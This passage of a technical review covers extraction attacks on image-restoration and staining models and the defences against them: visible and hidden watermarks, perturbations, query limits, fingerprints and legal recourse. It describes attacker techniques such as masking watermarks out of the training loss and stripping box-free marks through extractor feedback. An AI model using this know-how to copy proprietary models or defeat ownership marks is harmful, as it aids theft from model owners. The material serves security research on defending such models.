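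This evidence does not apply to a surrogate. A faithful copy would repeat the victim's pale clots and dark deposits, and might add errors on structures missing from its one example. Spingarn and Michaeli showed that the surrogates' outputs look like the victims' on a small number of images. They did not ask pathologists to make diagnoses from those outputs, so they did not show that a doctor would reach the same diagnosis. A direct test would add a round to de Haan and colleagues' study using the surrogate's stains, with slides from several hospitals and enough patients with rare diseases to reveal such errors.

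### What to publish

Journals can't simply tell authors to withhold their examples, because readers need to see the input next to the output to check whether a model has added a false membrane or left out a clot. De Haan and colleagues released example fields and all the images from their picture-quality ratings, but kept the raw whole-slide images private because they came from a patient database. The examples were still enough for Spingarn and Michaeli to make their copies.

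Spingarn and Michaeli state that the figures they took from papers were under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit, and that Visiopharm gave written permission for the images from its website. Such permission requirements offer little protection against model copying, because an attacker could save the same images with a web browser without asking.

Publishing one pair instead of ten would also do little to prevent copying, since each surrogate learned from a single pair. Smaller and more uniform crops should make copying harder, but they would also hide the rare structures that readers most need to check for mistakes. A journal could instead ask the model's owner to let independent pathologists run it on slides they choose, and publish their diagnoses with a few small examples. Reviewers would then see more failures than in a handful of selected figures, and fewer training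 pairs would be public.

A company has more freedom in its advertising. It can show a computed stain beside a chemical stain from a neighbouring section and leave out the H&E input, so visitors can see the quality of the result without getting a matched pair of input and output.

For diagnostic products, the company also has the advantage of its trials on real patients, which a rival can't copy from a figure. The rival would have to repeat them before hospitals could responsibly rely on its surrogate. The company is probably more likely to lose customers for research tools, because a laboratory may only want to count cells or see roughly where the collagen is, and can check the results itself.

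## Altering the returned images to prevent copying

The owner of a classifier can distort its confidence scores without changing its top label. If the model gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a cat, 20% a dog and 10% a fox, the service can return 50%, 5% and 45%. A customer who only needs the label still gets "cat", but a surrogate trained on the scores learns that cats look like foxes. Some defences in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* distort the scores only for suspicious queries. Attackers can undo part of the damage. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes one method, which averages the classifier's outputs over several altered versions of each input.

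An image service has no spare information to distort, because its customers are buying the pixels. Suppose the owner adds a change $\delta(x)$ to every output, so that the service returns

$$h(x) = f(x) + \delta(x).$$

A surrogate trained on these pictures approaches $h$ instead of $f$, which hardly matters to a rival because the service's own customers also receive the output of $h$. To keep a perfect copy of $h$ more than 5 grey levels from $f$, the owner would have to degrade every customer's picture by more than 5 grey levels. A useful alteration therefore has to harm the surrogate's training much more than it harms the picture.

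*Defense against Unauthorized Distillation in Image Restoration via Feature Space Perturbation* (Hu, Zheng and Lyu, 2025) reports that strong adversarial perturbations left a super-resolution model performing worse than the surrogates trained on its outputs. The model's SSIM fell from 0.831 to 0.094, while the four surrogates scored between 0.707 and 0.832. The surrogates could hardly have learned so much from ruined images, so they were probably also trained on the correct ones. The figures should be treated with some caution, because an SSIM near 0.1 is hard to reconcile with the damaged model's PSNR of 28 dB.

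### Defences borrowed from classifiers

Szyller and colleagues tried three kinds of defence on their image translation models. The first was adapted from DAWN, a watermarking scheme that returns wrong labels for a few of a client's queries and records them. If a suspect classifier later gives the same wrong labels, the owner has evidence of copying. For image models, they altered 0.5% of the returned pictures by blurring them, removing their colour or adding text. Traces of the alterations appeared in the surrogate's outputs during the first five to ten passes through the data and then vanished, while the surrogate learned its main task normally. This is probably because the L1 loss favours the median, which one altered picture in 200 barely moves.

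The second defense was a hidden fingerprint in every returned image. It failed before it could protect anything, because either the network that embeds the fingerprint produced random pixels or the detector did no better than guessing. The implementation may be at fault, so this failure is little evidence against hidden fingerprints in general.

The third was adversarial noise, which Szyller and colleagues designed to fool the victim model's discriminator, hoping it would also disrupt the surrogate's. The surrogate trained correctly anyway. The noise could change each pixel by up to 0.25, which is 64 grey levels if the pixels ran from 0 to 1, or 32 if they ran from −1 to 1. Customers would have noticed the noise in either case. The researchers call this a baseline experiment and give no scores for the altered pictures or the surrogate, so the failure of this one crude version doesn't show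 that the approach can't work.

They did not test their other objections. They reason that query monitoring won't help because their attacker sends natural images of the expected kind, and that defences which distort prediction scores have no equivalent for pictures. Noise that works against one surrogate may not work against another, so the owner would need to know the attacker's architecture or train several expensive GANs to find noise that transfers. They also expect any such protection to be temporary, citing earlier research on facial recognition. An attacker can store the pictures and wait for an architecture that the noise doesn't affect.

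### Visible watermarks

Spingarn and Michaeli tested two simple defences against their single-example attack, using the same 27 non-blind combinations of model and photo collection as before. The table gives the surrogate's fidelity in decibels for six of these combinations.

| Victim model and photographs | No defence | Watermark | Watermarked area left out of training | JPEG, quality 75 | JPEG, very low quality |
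|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR, BSD100 | 38.85 | 12.19 | 35.48 | 36.92 | 13.54 |
| SwinIR, BSD100 | 38.88 | 26.13 | 35.74 | 36.68 | 24.44 |
| BSRGAN, Urban100 | 42.69 | 13.44 | 34.66 | 36.08 | 12.01 |
| Restormer, CBSD68 | 39.19 | 18.56 | 37.06 | 37.79 | 16.77 |
| SCUNetG, Kodak24 | 34.87 | 22.38 | 30.75 | 33.25 | 20.18 |
| Uformer, blurred BSD | 45.23 | 26.45 | 42.58 | 43.15 | 18.99 |

A visible watermark on the returned images ruined the surrogate model if the attacker ignored it. The EDSR surrogate's RMSE rose from 2.9 to 63 grey levels. The denoising surrogates scored between 18.56 and 22.38 dB, about the same as the noisy photographs themselves. The BSRGAN surrogate produced blurry pictures with altered colours, while the Uformer surrogate seems to have learned the watermark and added it to new pictures.

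But an attacker can see a watermark, or find it with existing detection software, and leave the marked area $M$ out of the loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{p \notin M} \big(f(x)_p - g_\theta(x)_p\big)^2.$$

This brought the EDSR surrogate back to an RMSE of 4.3. The attacker loses only the training pixels under the mark, because the mark covers only the output. The attacker still has the whole input, so every unmarked output pixel has its complete input window.

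Spingarn and Michaeli conclude that watermarks don't prevent copying unless they cover much of the picture. That is fair, but calling the remaining loss slight understates it. The loss averages 3.0 dB and reaches 8.0 dB for BSRGAN on Urban100. Without a watermark, 25 of the 27 surrogates exceeded the 34.15 dB threshold. With the marked area left out, 17 exceeded it and one equaled it.

An API customer could probably make up the difference with a second query. A service could put watermarks on free previews, but it would have to remove them for paying customers, and one purchase is enough for this attack. Someone publishing an example could instead overlay small marks on both the input and the output, spaced more closely than the model's effective receptive field. Almost every input window would then contain a mark, but readers could still judge most of the picture. Nobody seems to have tested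 this.

### JPEG compression

JPEG compression discards more detail at lower quality settings. At quality 75, a common setting, it reduced the surrogates' fidelity by 0.2 to 6.6 dB, averaging 2.1 dB, and 21 of the 27 surrogates stayed above the threshold. Spingarn and Michaeli suggest that JPEG may be an effective defence against their basic attack, but in 26 of the 27 combinations it reduced fidelity less than a watermark that the attacker had left out of the loss.

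Compression also degrades the customer's image. A photograph saved as a JPEG at quality 75 often has a PSNR in the mid-30s of dB relative to the original. The surrogate's output may therefore be about as close to the model's uncompressed output as the file that a paying customer downloads.

The very low setting did stop the basic attack, with surrogates scoring between 10.87 and 24.44 dB, but Spingarn and Michaeli consider pictures compressed this heavily unacceptable for users. (They give the setting as 5 in their text and 10 in the column heading of their results.) Even heavy compression usually leaves a photograph at around 25 dB or better, so most surrogates were much further from the victim's output than the compressed pictures they had learned from. This suggests that the training failed, and that a better method might copy the victim more closely.

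Spingarn and Michaeli propose one but did not test it. The attacker would compress the surrogate's output in the same way before comparing it:

$$\min_\theta \big\|\text{JPEG}(f(x)) - \text{JPEG}(g_\theta(x))\big\|^2.$$

Rounding gives no useful gradient, so training would need a smooth approximation of it. The attacker can leave out a watermark in the same way, by blanking the marked area instead of applying compression. In general, if the attacker can reproduce an alteration, they can include it in the loss and learn from whatever it leaves intact. Such an alteration protects only the information it destroys, which customers also lose.

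### Perturbations aimed at the surrogate's training

Hu and colleagues' own defence, Adaptive Singular Value Perturbation, leaves the returned picture alone. It protects the feature maps, the intermediate results inside the network, which some surrogates learn to match in addition to the final output. The method decomposes a feature map $X$ into patterns of different strengths, called singular values, and multiplies the strongest $k$ by a factor $h$ of 100 or more:

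$$X = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}, \qquad X' = U\Sigma' V^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \sigma'_j = \begin{cases} h\,\sigma_j & j \le k \\ \sigma_j & j > k. \end{cases}$$

The surrogate receives $X'$, while the victim model continues with $X$ and returns a clean image. In super-resolution, this reduced the SSIM of a small ResNet-9 surrogate from 0.764 to 0.106 and that of a SwinIR surrogate from 0.838 to 0.706.

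Distorting the features offers no protection for an ordinary image service, because an attacker who receives only pictures never sees them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the defense works only if the surrogate relies on matching the victim's features. They recommend the method for open-source models, but anyone who has the code and weights could remove it. The distortion also may not hide much. Some of the strongest effects came from amplifying 80% or all of the singular values, and amplifying all of them gives $X' = hX$, which a surrogate could undo by rescaling the features.

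Another approach is to perturb the picture in a way that people barely notice but misleads a model during training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *RAPID* for services that generate pictures from text. They assume the attacker trains a latent diffusion model, which uses an encoder to compress each picture before learning from it. A small change in the pixels can cause a large change in the compressed version.

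Slow processing is a serious obstacle for such methods. Wang and colleagues timed how long several methods took to compute a separate perturbation for each 1024 × 1024 picture on a professional graphics card. The fastest took 4.5 seconds per picture, and three others took about two minutes. RAPID avoids this delay by training the perturbation into the service's decoder, the last network to process the picture. On prompts based on animal faces, RAPID raised the FID of a surrogate copying the PixArt generator from 60.13 to 132.62. When the service used a different generator, SSD, the surrogate's FID rose only from 40.14 to 48.67.

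These results probably don't apply to the restoration models that Spingarn and Michaeli copied. The surrogates in that work learn directly from pixels and have no separate encoder for the perturbation to disrupt, so they would most likely just reproduce the faint perturbation. RAPID might be more useful for image-editing models that follow written instructions, since attackers who copy them often train latent diffusion models, but Wang and colleagues did not test editing models. An attacker might also clean the images before training. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) presents evidence that publicly available models can remove protective perturbations.

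*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) changes the random numbers used to generate images rather than the finished images. When several accounts send similar requests, the service gives them related random numbers, so an attacker with many accounts collects less varied training data. Each account still receives outputs with the usual distribution. The method could be applied to diffusion-based restorers and editors, but not to deterministic restorers, which use no random numbers. It would not hinder an attacker who uses a single account.

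### Fewer queries and smaller pictures

Owners can also limit how many images each customer receives. At 100 images per account per day, the 2,000 queries that Mi and colleagues used for each commercial function would take 20 days, and the 80,000 in Szyller and colleagues' anime attack would take more than two years. With 40 accounts, the times fall to half a day and 20 days. The same limit would make a photographer wait 20 days to enlarge 2,000 wedding pictures. These figures are calculations, as none of the extraction studies tested a limit on a real service. A limit cannot stop an attacker who needs only one pair of input and output images, because any usable service must return at least one image.

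Monitoring has similar weaknesses. Boundary-based detectors are of little use on image queries, and Wang and colleagues and Diao and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. A service might still notice unusual query volumes and respond without blocking the customer. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic, which reroutes requests for its language model Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model if a detector flags them as copying attempts. An image service could likewise switch suspicious accounts to a weaker restorer, but honest customers flagged by mistake would get worse pictures. Monitoring also can't detect copying from published examples.

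Nobody appears to have measured how well low-resolution previews protect a model, but the effect should depend on the task. For 4x super-resolution, an input-sized preview would look almost the same as the input, so it would reveal very little. For other tasks, shrinking the output may not help much. With the 5 × 5 filter described earlier, a 512 × 512 output shrunk to half its width and height would still give 65,536 equations in 25 unknowns. In either case, the customer eventually pays for the full-sized image and then has a complete input-output pair.

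Publishing smaller examples makes copying harder. None of Spingarn and Michaeli's copies of blind restorers succeeded with a single 128 × 128 example, so publishing a crop of that size is a reasonable precaution for the owner of such a model, as long as the website doesn't show dozens of such crops.

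## Proving that a model was copied

No alteration of the returned images reliably prevents copying, so an owner may have to look for evidence of copying afterwards. The owner can hide a mark in every returned image and check whether a suspect model's outputs contain it, or compare the suspect model's behavior with that of the original.

### A hidden mark that the surrogate learns

A model's owner can read a box-free watermark from a suspect model's ordinary output images. Other watermarks require access to the model's weights or a special input. In *Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) built what they describe as the first box-free system for image processing models. One network does the task, such as removing rain from photographs or ribs from chest X-rays. A second network, the embedder, hides a picture in each output (a flower in the photographs,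 a conference logo in the X-rays), and a third, the extractor, recovers it.

The owner trains the embedder and extractor together. The embedder's loss penalizes visible changes to the output. The extractor has to return the flower or logo from a marked image and a blank white picture from an unmarked one. When the researchers dropped the blank-picture requirement, the extractor produced a mark from unmarked images too, which would make an extracted mark worthless as evidence.

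To see why a surrogate inherits the mark, suppose that the embedder adds the same faint signal $\delta$ to every output. The attacker's L2 loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big\|g(x) - (f(x)+\delta)\big\|^2,$$

which reaches zero only if $g(x) = f(x)+\delta$. A surrogate that copied $f$ perfectly but left out the mark would still have a loss of $\|\delta\|^2$, so training pushes it to add the mark. The attacker can't see the mark, and so can't leave it out of the loss as they could a visible watermark.

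This push is weak because the mark is faint. The PSNR between marked and unmarked outputs was 47.89 dB for the X-rays and 39.98 dB for the photographs, equivalent to RMSEs of 1.0 and 2.6 grey levels. Spingarn and Michaeli's threshold for a successful copy allows an RMSE of 5, so a surrogate could pass it without learning the mark.

Surrogates also reproduce the mark imperfectly, so an extractor trained only on clean marked images usually fails to recognize it. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate of their own, a U-Net with L2 loss, and trained the extractor further on its outputs. The table gives the share of test images from other surrogates in which the extractor found the mark.

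| Surrogate and its loss | X-rays | Rain removal | X-rays, no practice surrogate | Rain removal, no practice surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network, L2 | 92% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual networks (9 or 16 blocks), L2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| U-Net, L2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| U-Net, L1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| U-Net, L1 and adversarial | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
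| U-Net, L2 and adversarial | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| U-Net, perceptual | 88% | 86% | 0% | 24% |
| U-Net, perceptual and adversarial | 92% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The extractor needed only one practice surrogate to recognize the mark in copies with other architectures and losses. The watermark from an older method, which hides 64 bits in the pixels, survived only in the U-Net copies.

In those tests, the owner's and attacker's images came from the same collection. The journal version, *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), used different photo collections for the owner and the attacker in the rain-removal test, and detection stayed at 99% or higher. But the mark disappeared from weak surrogates. As the researchers widened a plain convolutional network from 8 to 256 channels, its PSNR on the X-ray task rose from 20.77 to 23.55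 dB and detection rose from 3% to 99%. They argue that a surrogate too poor to carry the mark does the owner little harm.

A separate embedder offers little protection if a customer has the program on their own machine and can skip the embedding step. The owner can instead train the task model to add the mark itself, though this lowers output quality somewhat. Task performance fell from 25.81 to 24.49 dB for Zhang and colleagues' rib-removal model and from 32.49 to 32.13 dB for their rain-removal model. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) reports a loss of up to 0.5 dB for the restoration network MPRNet and about 2 dB for the super-resolution network CFSRCNN. Its marks were also less robust in these two networks than in GANs.

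### Cropped training images and single-pair copies

Attackers often crop, rotate or resize their training pairs to get more training data from them. In *Exploring Structure Consistency for Deep Model Watermarking*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that this reduced detection of the original watermark to 0% for every architecture and loss they tested.

The L2 loss explains why. If the attacker applies a random alteration $T$ to both images of a pair, the surrogate receives $T(x)$ and has to predict $T(f(x)) + T(\delta)$. It can't tell from the picture where the mark has moved, so its best prediction is

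$$T(f(x)) + \mathbb{E}\big[T(\delta)\big].$$

The second term averages the mark over all its possible positions and angles. For example, stripes that alternately brighten and darken the image by two levels average to zero if half the crops shift them by one stripe. Zhang and colleagues tried marks that repeat across the image, but these failed too.

The researchers solved this by attaching the mark to the picture's content. The new embedder hides a colour along the edges of objects, and the colour encodes the owner's identity. Edges are still present after cropping and rotation, so the surrogate can learn to mark them. With cropping, rotation and resizing, the extractor found this mark in 95% to 99% of the surrogates' outputs, except for a surrogate trained with perceptual loss alone (57%). The change to the returned image was somewhat larger, with a PSNR of 37.86 dB (an RMSE of 3.3 grey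 levels). The method also allows only about 2,000 different marks, because the colour values are spaced 20 levels apart.

The edge mark was fairly robust when the surrogate also learned from unmarked images. The extractor still found it in 68% of outputs when half the training pairs were unmarked, and in 78% after further training on an equal number of unmarked pairs.

It is unclear whether either kind of mark would survive in a surrogate trained on a single pair. The watermarks Spingarn and Michaeli tested were visible. Their surrogates learn from thousands of small windows, and a small window usually doesn't show where in the picture it came from. A mark tied to fixed positions would therefore look like noise, as it does after random cropping. A large surrogate might memorize the mark on its one training image, but nothing in its training would lead it to add the mark to other images. An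 edge mark should survive better, because one photograph contains many edges and the same rule applies to all of them. To test this, researchers could train both the practice surrogate and the suspect on one pair each.

The owner also has to mark images before publishing them. The stain examples that de Haan and colleagues released can't reveal a copied model if they contain no hidden mark, and the owner can't withdraw images that others have already downloaded.

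### Letting others use the extractor

*Decoder Gradient Shield* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2025) shows that an owner who lets the public check images for a mark also helps attackers remove it. The extractor returns a picture, which reveals how close an altered image is to having no mark. An attacker can use this feedback to train a network that removes marks, then train a surrogate on the cleaned images. In the paper's tests, the attack worked on the edge-based system.

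Their defence slightly changes what the extractor returns. Let $W$ be the mark and $Z$ the extractor's true output. Whenever $Z$ closely matches $W$, the service returns

$$Z^* = -PZ + (P+I)W = W - P(Z-W),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $P$ is a positive definite matrix (in the tests, a diagonal one with small positive entries). An honest user sends an image with an intact mark, so $Z \approx W$ and the answer is almost exactly $W$.

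For an attacker, the minus sign reverses the feedback. Suppose a pixel of the mark has a value of 100, and a removal attempt moves the extractor's output to 110, closer to the blank value of 255. If the entry of $P$ is 0.0001, the service returns 99.999. The attempt appears to have moved the output slightly away from blank, and the change is so small that training hardly progresses. The entries of $P$ differ from one another, so an attacker who guesses that the direction is reversed can't fully correct it by changing the sign.

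An and colleagues tested the defence on rain removal and style transfer, using greyscale images of 256 × 256 pixels. The attack left the extractor's output almost white when there was no defence, but with the defence the attacker's loss barely fell and the extractor still found the mark. The calculation took less than 0.2 milliseconds per image. Reversing the sign helped the attacker unless the entries of $P$ were about $10^{-6}$ or smaller, and the researchers acknowledge that someone who could estimate $Z$ from $Z^*$ would defeat the defence.

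The formula may be more elaborate than necessary. With entries below $10^{-4}$, it changes each pixel by less than 0.03 grey levels, so after rounding to an 8-bit image the service would return exactly $W$. Returning the stored copy of the mark, or just the word "yes", should protect the extractor about as well. An owner could also give the extractor only to a court's expert, but then the public couldn't check images.

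Protecting the extractor doesn't block every way to remove a watermark. *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports removing box-free marks with a 100% success rate, at an image quality of up to 34.69 dB.

### Fingerprints of unmodified models

A fingerprint doesn't require the owner to have changed the model or its outputs. Quan, Teng and colleagues developed one for restoration models in *Fingerprinting Deep Image Restoration Models*. It rests on the "critical image", which lies near the boundary between pictures that a model restores well and pictures that it doesn't. They start from random noise and adjust the image $X$ to solve

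$$\min_X \; \big\|X - f(D(X))\big\|^2 - \lambda\,\|\nabla X\|_1.$$

Here $D$ degrades the image, for example by adding noise or shrinking it, so the first term is small when the model restores $X$ accurately. The second term rewards large differences between neighbouring pixels, which natural photographs mostly lack. After 5,000 steps, the result is an abstract pattern whose colours, shapes and scale depend on the model. The same model produces similar patterns from different starting noise.

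The owner makes a critical image for the suspect model in the same way. For each image, the researchers summarize the colours and local textures in a list of 30 numbers, $h$, and they declare a match if

$$d = \frac{\|h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{suspect}}\|^2}{30} < 1.39\times 10^{-4}.$$

The test covered six denoisers and six super-resolution models, with three modified copies of each. One copy had some of its smallest weights set to zero, one went through further training, and one had its weights rounded to 8 bits. All 36 copies matched their originals. Two fingerprints adapted from classifiers recognized 67% and 78% of the denoiser copies, but only 0% and 61% of the super-resolution copies.

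No independently trained models matched, but some came close. The smallest distance between two different denoisers was 1.11 times the threshold. When the researchers trained Restormer separately on six datasets, the two closest versions were 1.13 times the threshold apart. Since $d$ is a squared distance, these pairs were only about 5% or 6% beyond the threshold in ordinary distance. The three tests contained 45 pairs in total. Even if the pairs were independent, finding no false matches among them would be compatible with a false-match rate of about 6%.

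The threshold also has a weak statistical basis. Quan and colleagues assume that the 30 differences are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.015, and set the threshold so that 5% of such comparisons fall below it. The paper applies this assumption to similar models, which would mean that 95% of true copies fail the test. If the assumption described unrelated models instead, one in 20 would match by chance. The method therefore works in practice because of the measured distances, not because of this calculation.

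A more important limitation for model extraction is that every copy in these tests started with the original's weights. A surrogate starts with its own weights and learns only from the victim's outputs on ordinary pictures, so it might match the victim closely on photographs but behave differently on the strange patterns that make up a fingerprint. The method also needs the suspect model's gradients, which the original's owner can't normally get from a rival's API without the rival's cooperation or a court order.

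### What a match proves

The weight of a match depends on how often it would occur without copying:

$$\frac{P(\text{copied} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{independent} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{copied})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{independent})} \times \frac{P(\text{copied})}{P(\text{independent})}.$$

If a test detects 95% of copies and wrongly matches 1% of independent models, a match multiplies the odds of copying by 95. An owner who tests 1,000 rival models, one of them a copy, should still expect about ten false matches. Similar outputs alone may barely change the odds, because restorers trained separately with L2 loss can converge on nearly the same answer.

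A hidden logo should be much stronger evidence, since nothing in an independent restorer's training would lead it to produce one. Zhang and colleagues report no false positives in their comparison of whole-image and edge marks. However, they train the extractor on marked outputs from a surrogate, while its unmarked examples are the task's input images and clean target images, with no outputs from a surrogate trained on unmarked images. The extractor could therefore partly learn to detect traces that neural networks leave in images, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that such shared traces help it detect marks in copies with other architectures. An owner should test the extractor on many restorers that competitors trained without copying.

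The correlation score used for the original mark can also mislead. It compares the extracted picture $R$ with the mark $W$:

$$\text{NC} = \frac{\langle R, W\rangle}{\|R\|\,\|W\|},$$

and counts anything above 0.95 as a match. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a 32 × 32 logo on a white background of 256 × 256 pixels. If the formula uses ordinary pixel values, a completely blank picture would score at least 0.99 against that mark. Their second test, a small classifier trained to tell marked from unmarked images, avoids this particular problem.

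Someone can also forge a mark. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* describes a way to do this for hidden image watermarks, using a single marked picture. A dishonest owner could instead train a new extractor to produce a logo from a rival's outputs. An attacker might add their own mark to the victim's images before training on them, so that both sides can show a mark. With extra training, Zhang and colleagues' extractor still found the original mark in at least 99% of such cases, but they acknowledge that this doesn't settle whose mark came first.

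Owners can reduce these doubts by depositing the mark and extractor with a third party before any dispute. An independent expert could then collect new outputs from the suspect model, mix them with outputs from unrelated models and run the extractor without knowing which is which.

Even a reliable match shows only that marked images influenced the suspect model. Its developer may have collected them through the owner's API, or downloaded a public dataset without knowing where the images came from. The mark also doesn't show how much of the model came from the victim, since it can survive when half the training pairs are unmarked.

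### From technical evidence to a legal claim

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an extracted mark could serve as legal evidence, but a court would also have to decide whether the copying was unlawful. Oliynyk and colleagues write that current law protects machine-learning models as trade secrets, and that owners have no legal protection once a model leaks. The second claim is too broad, because someone who steals a secret can still be liable for the theft. But trade secret law does protect information only while it is secret, and it doesn't forbid every way of discovering a secret.

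The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 doesn't count reverse engineering or independent derivation as improper means of acquiring a secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, allows people to acquire a secret by observing or testing a product that is publicly available, or one that they lawfully possess if no valid duty restricts them. Someone who trains a surrogate on a published figure could argue that they learned from a publicly available product. The surrogate also doesn't contain the victim model's weights, so the owner would have to show that the copied behaviour was itself a secret.

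An owner has a clearer claim, for breach of contract, against a customer who agreed not to use the service's outputs to build a competing model. A hidden mark would support that claim, especially if it identified the customer. Zhang and colleagues trained a single embedder to hide any of ten logos, intended for different releases of a model, but a service could also assign marks to accounts. Together with query logs, such a mark could link a surrogate to the customer who collected its training images.
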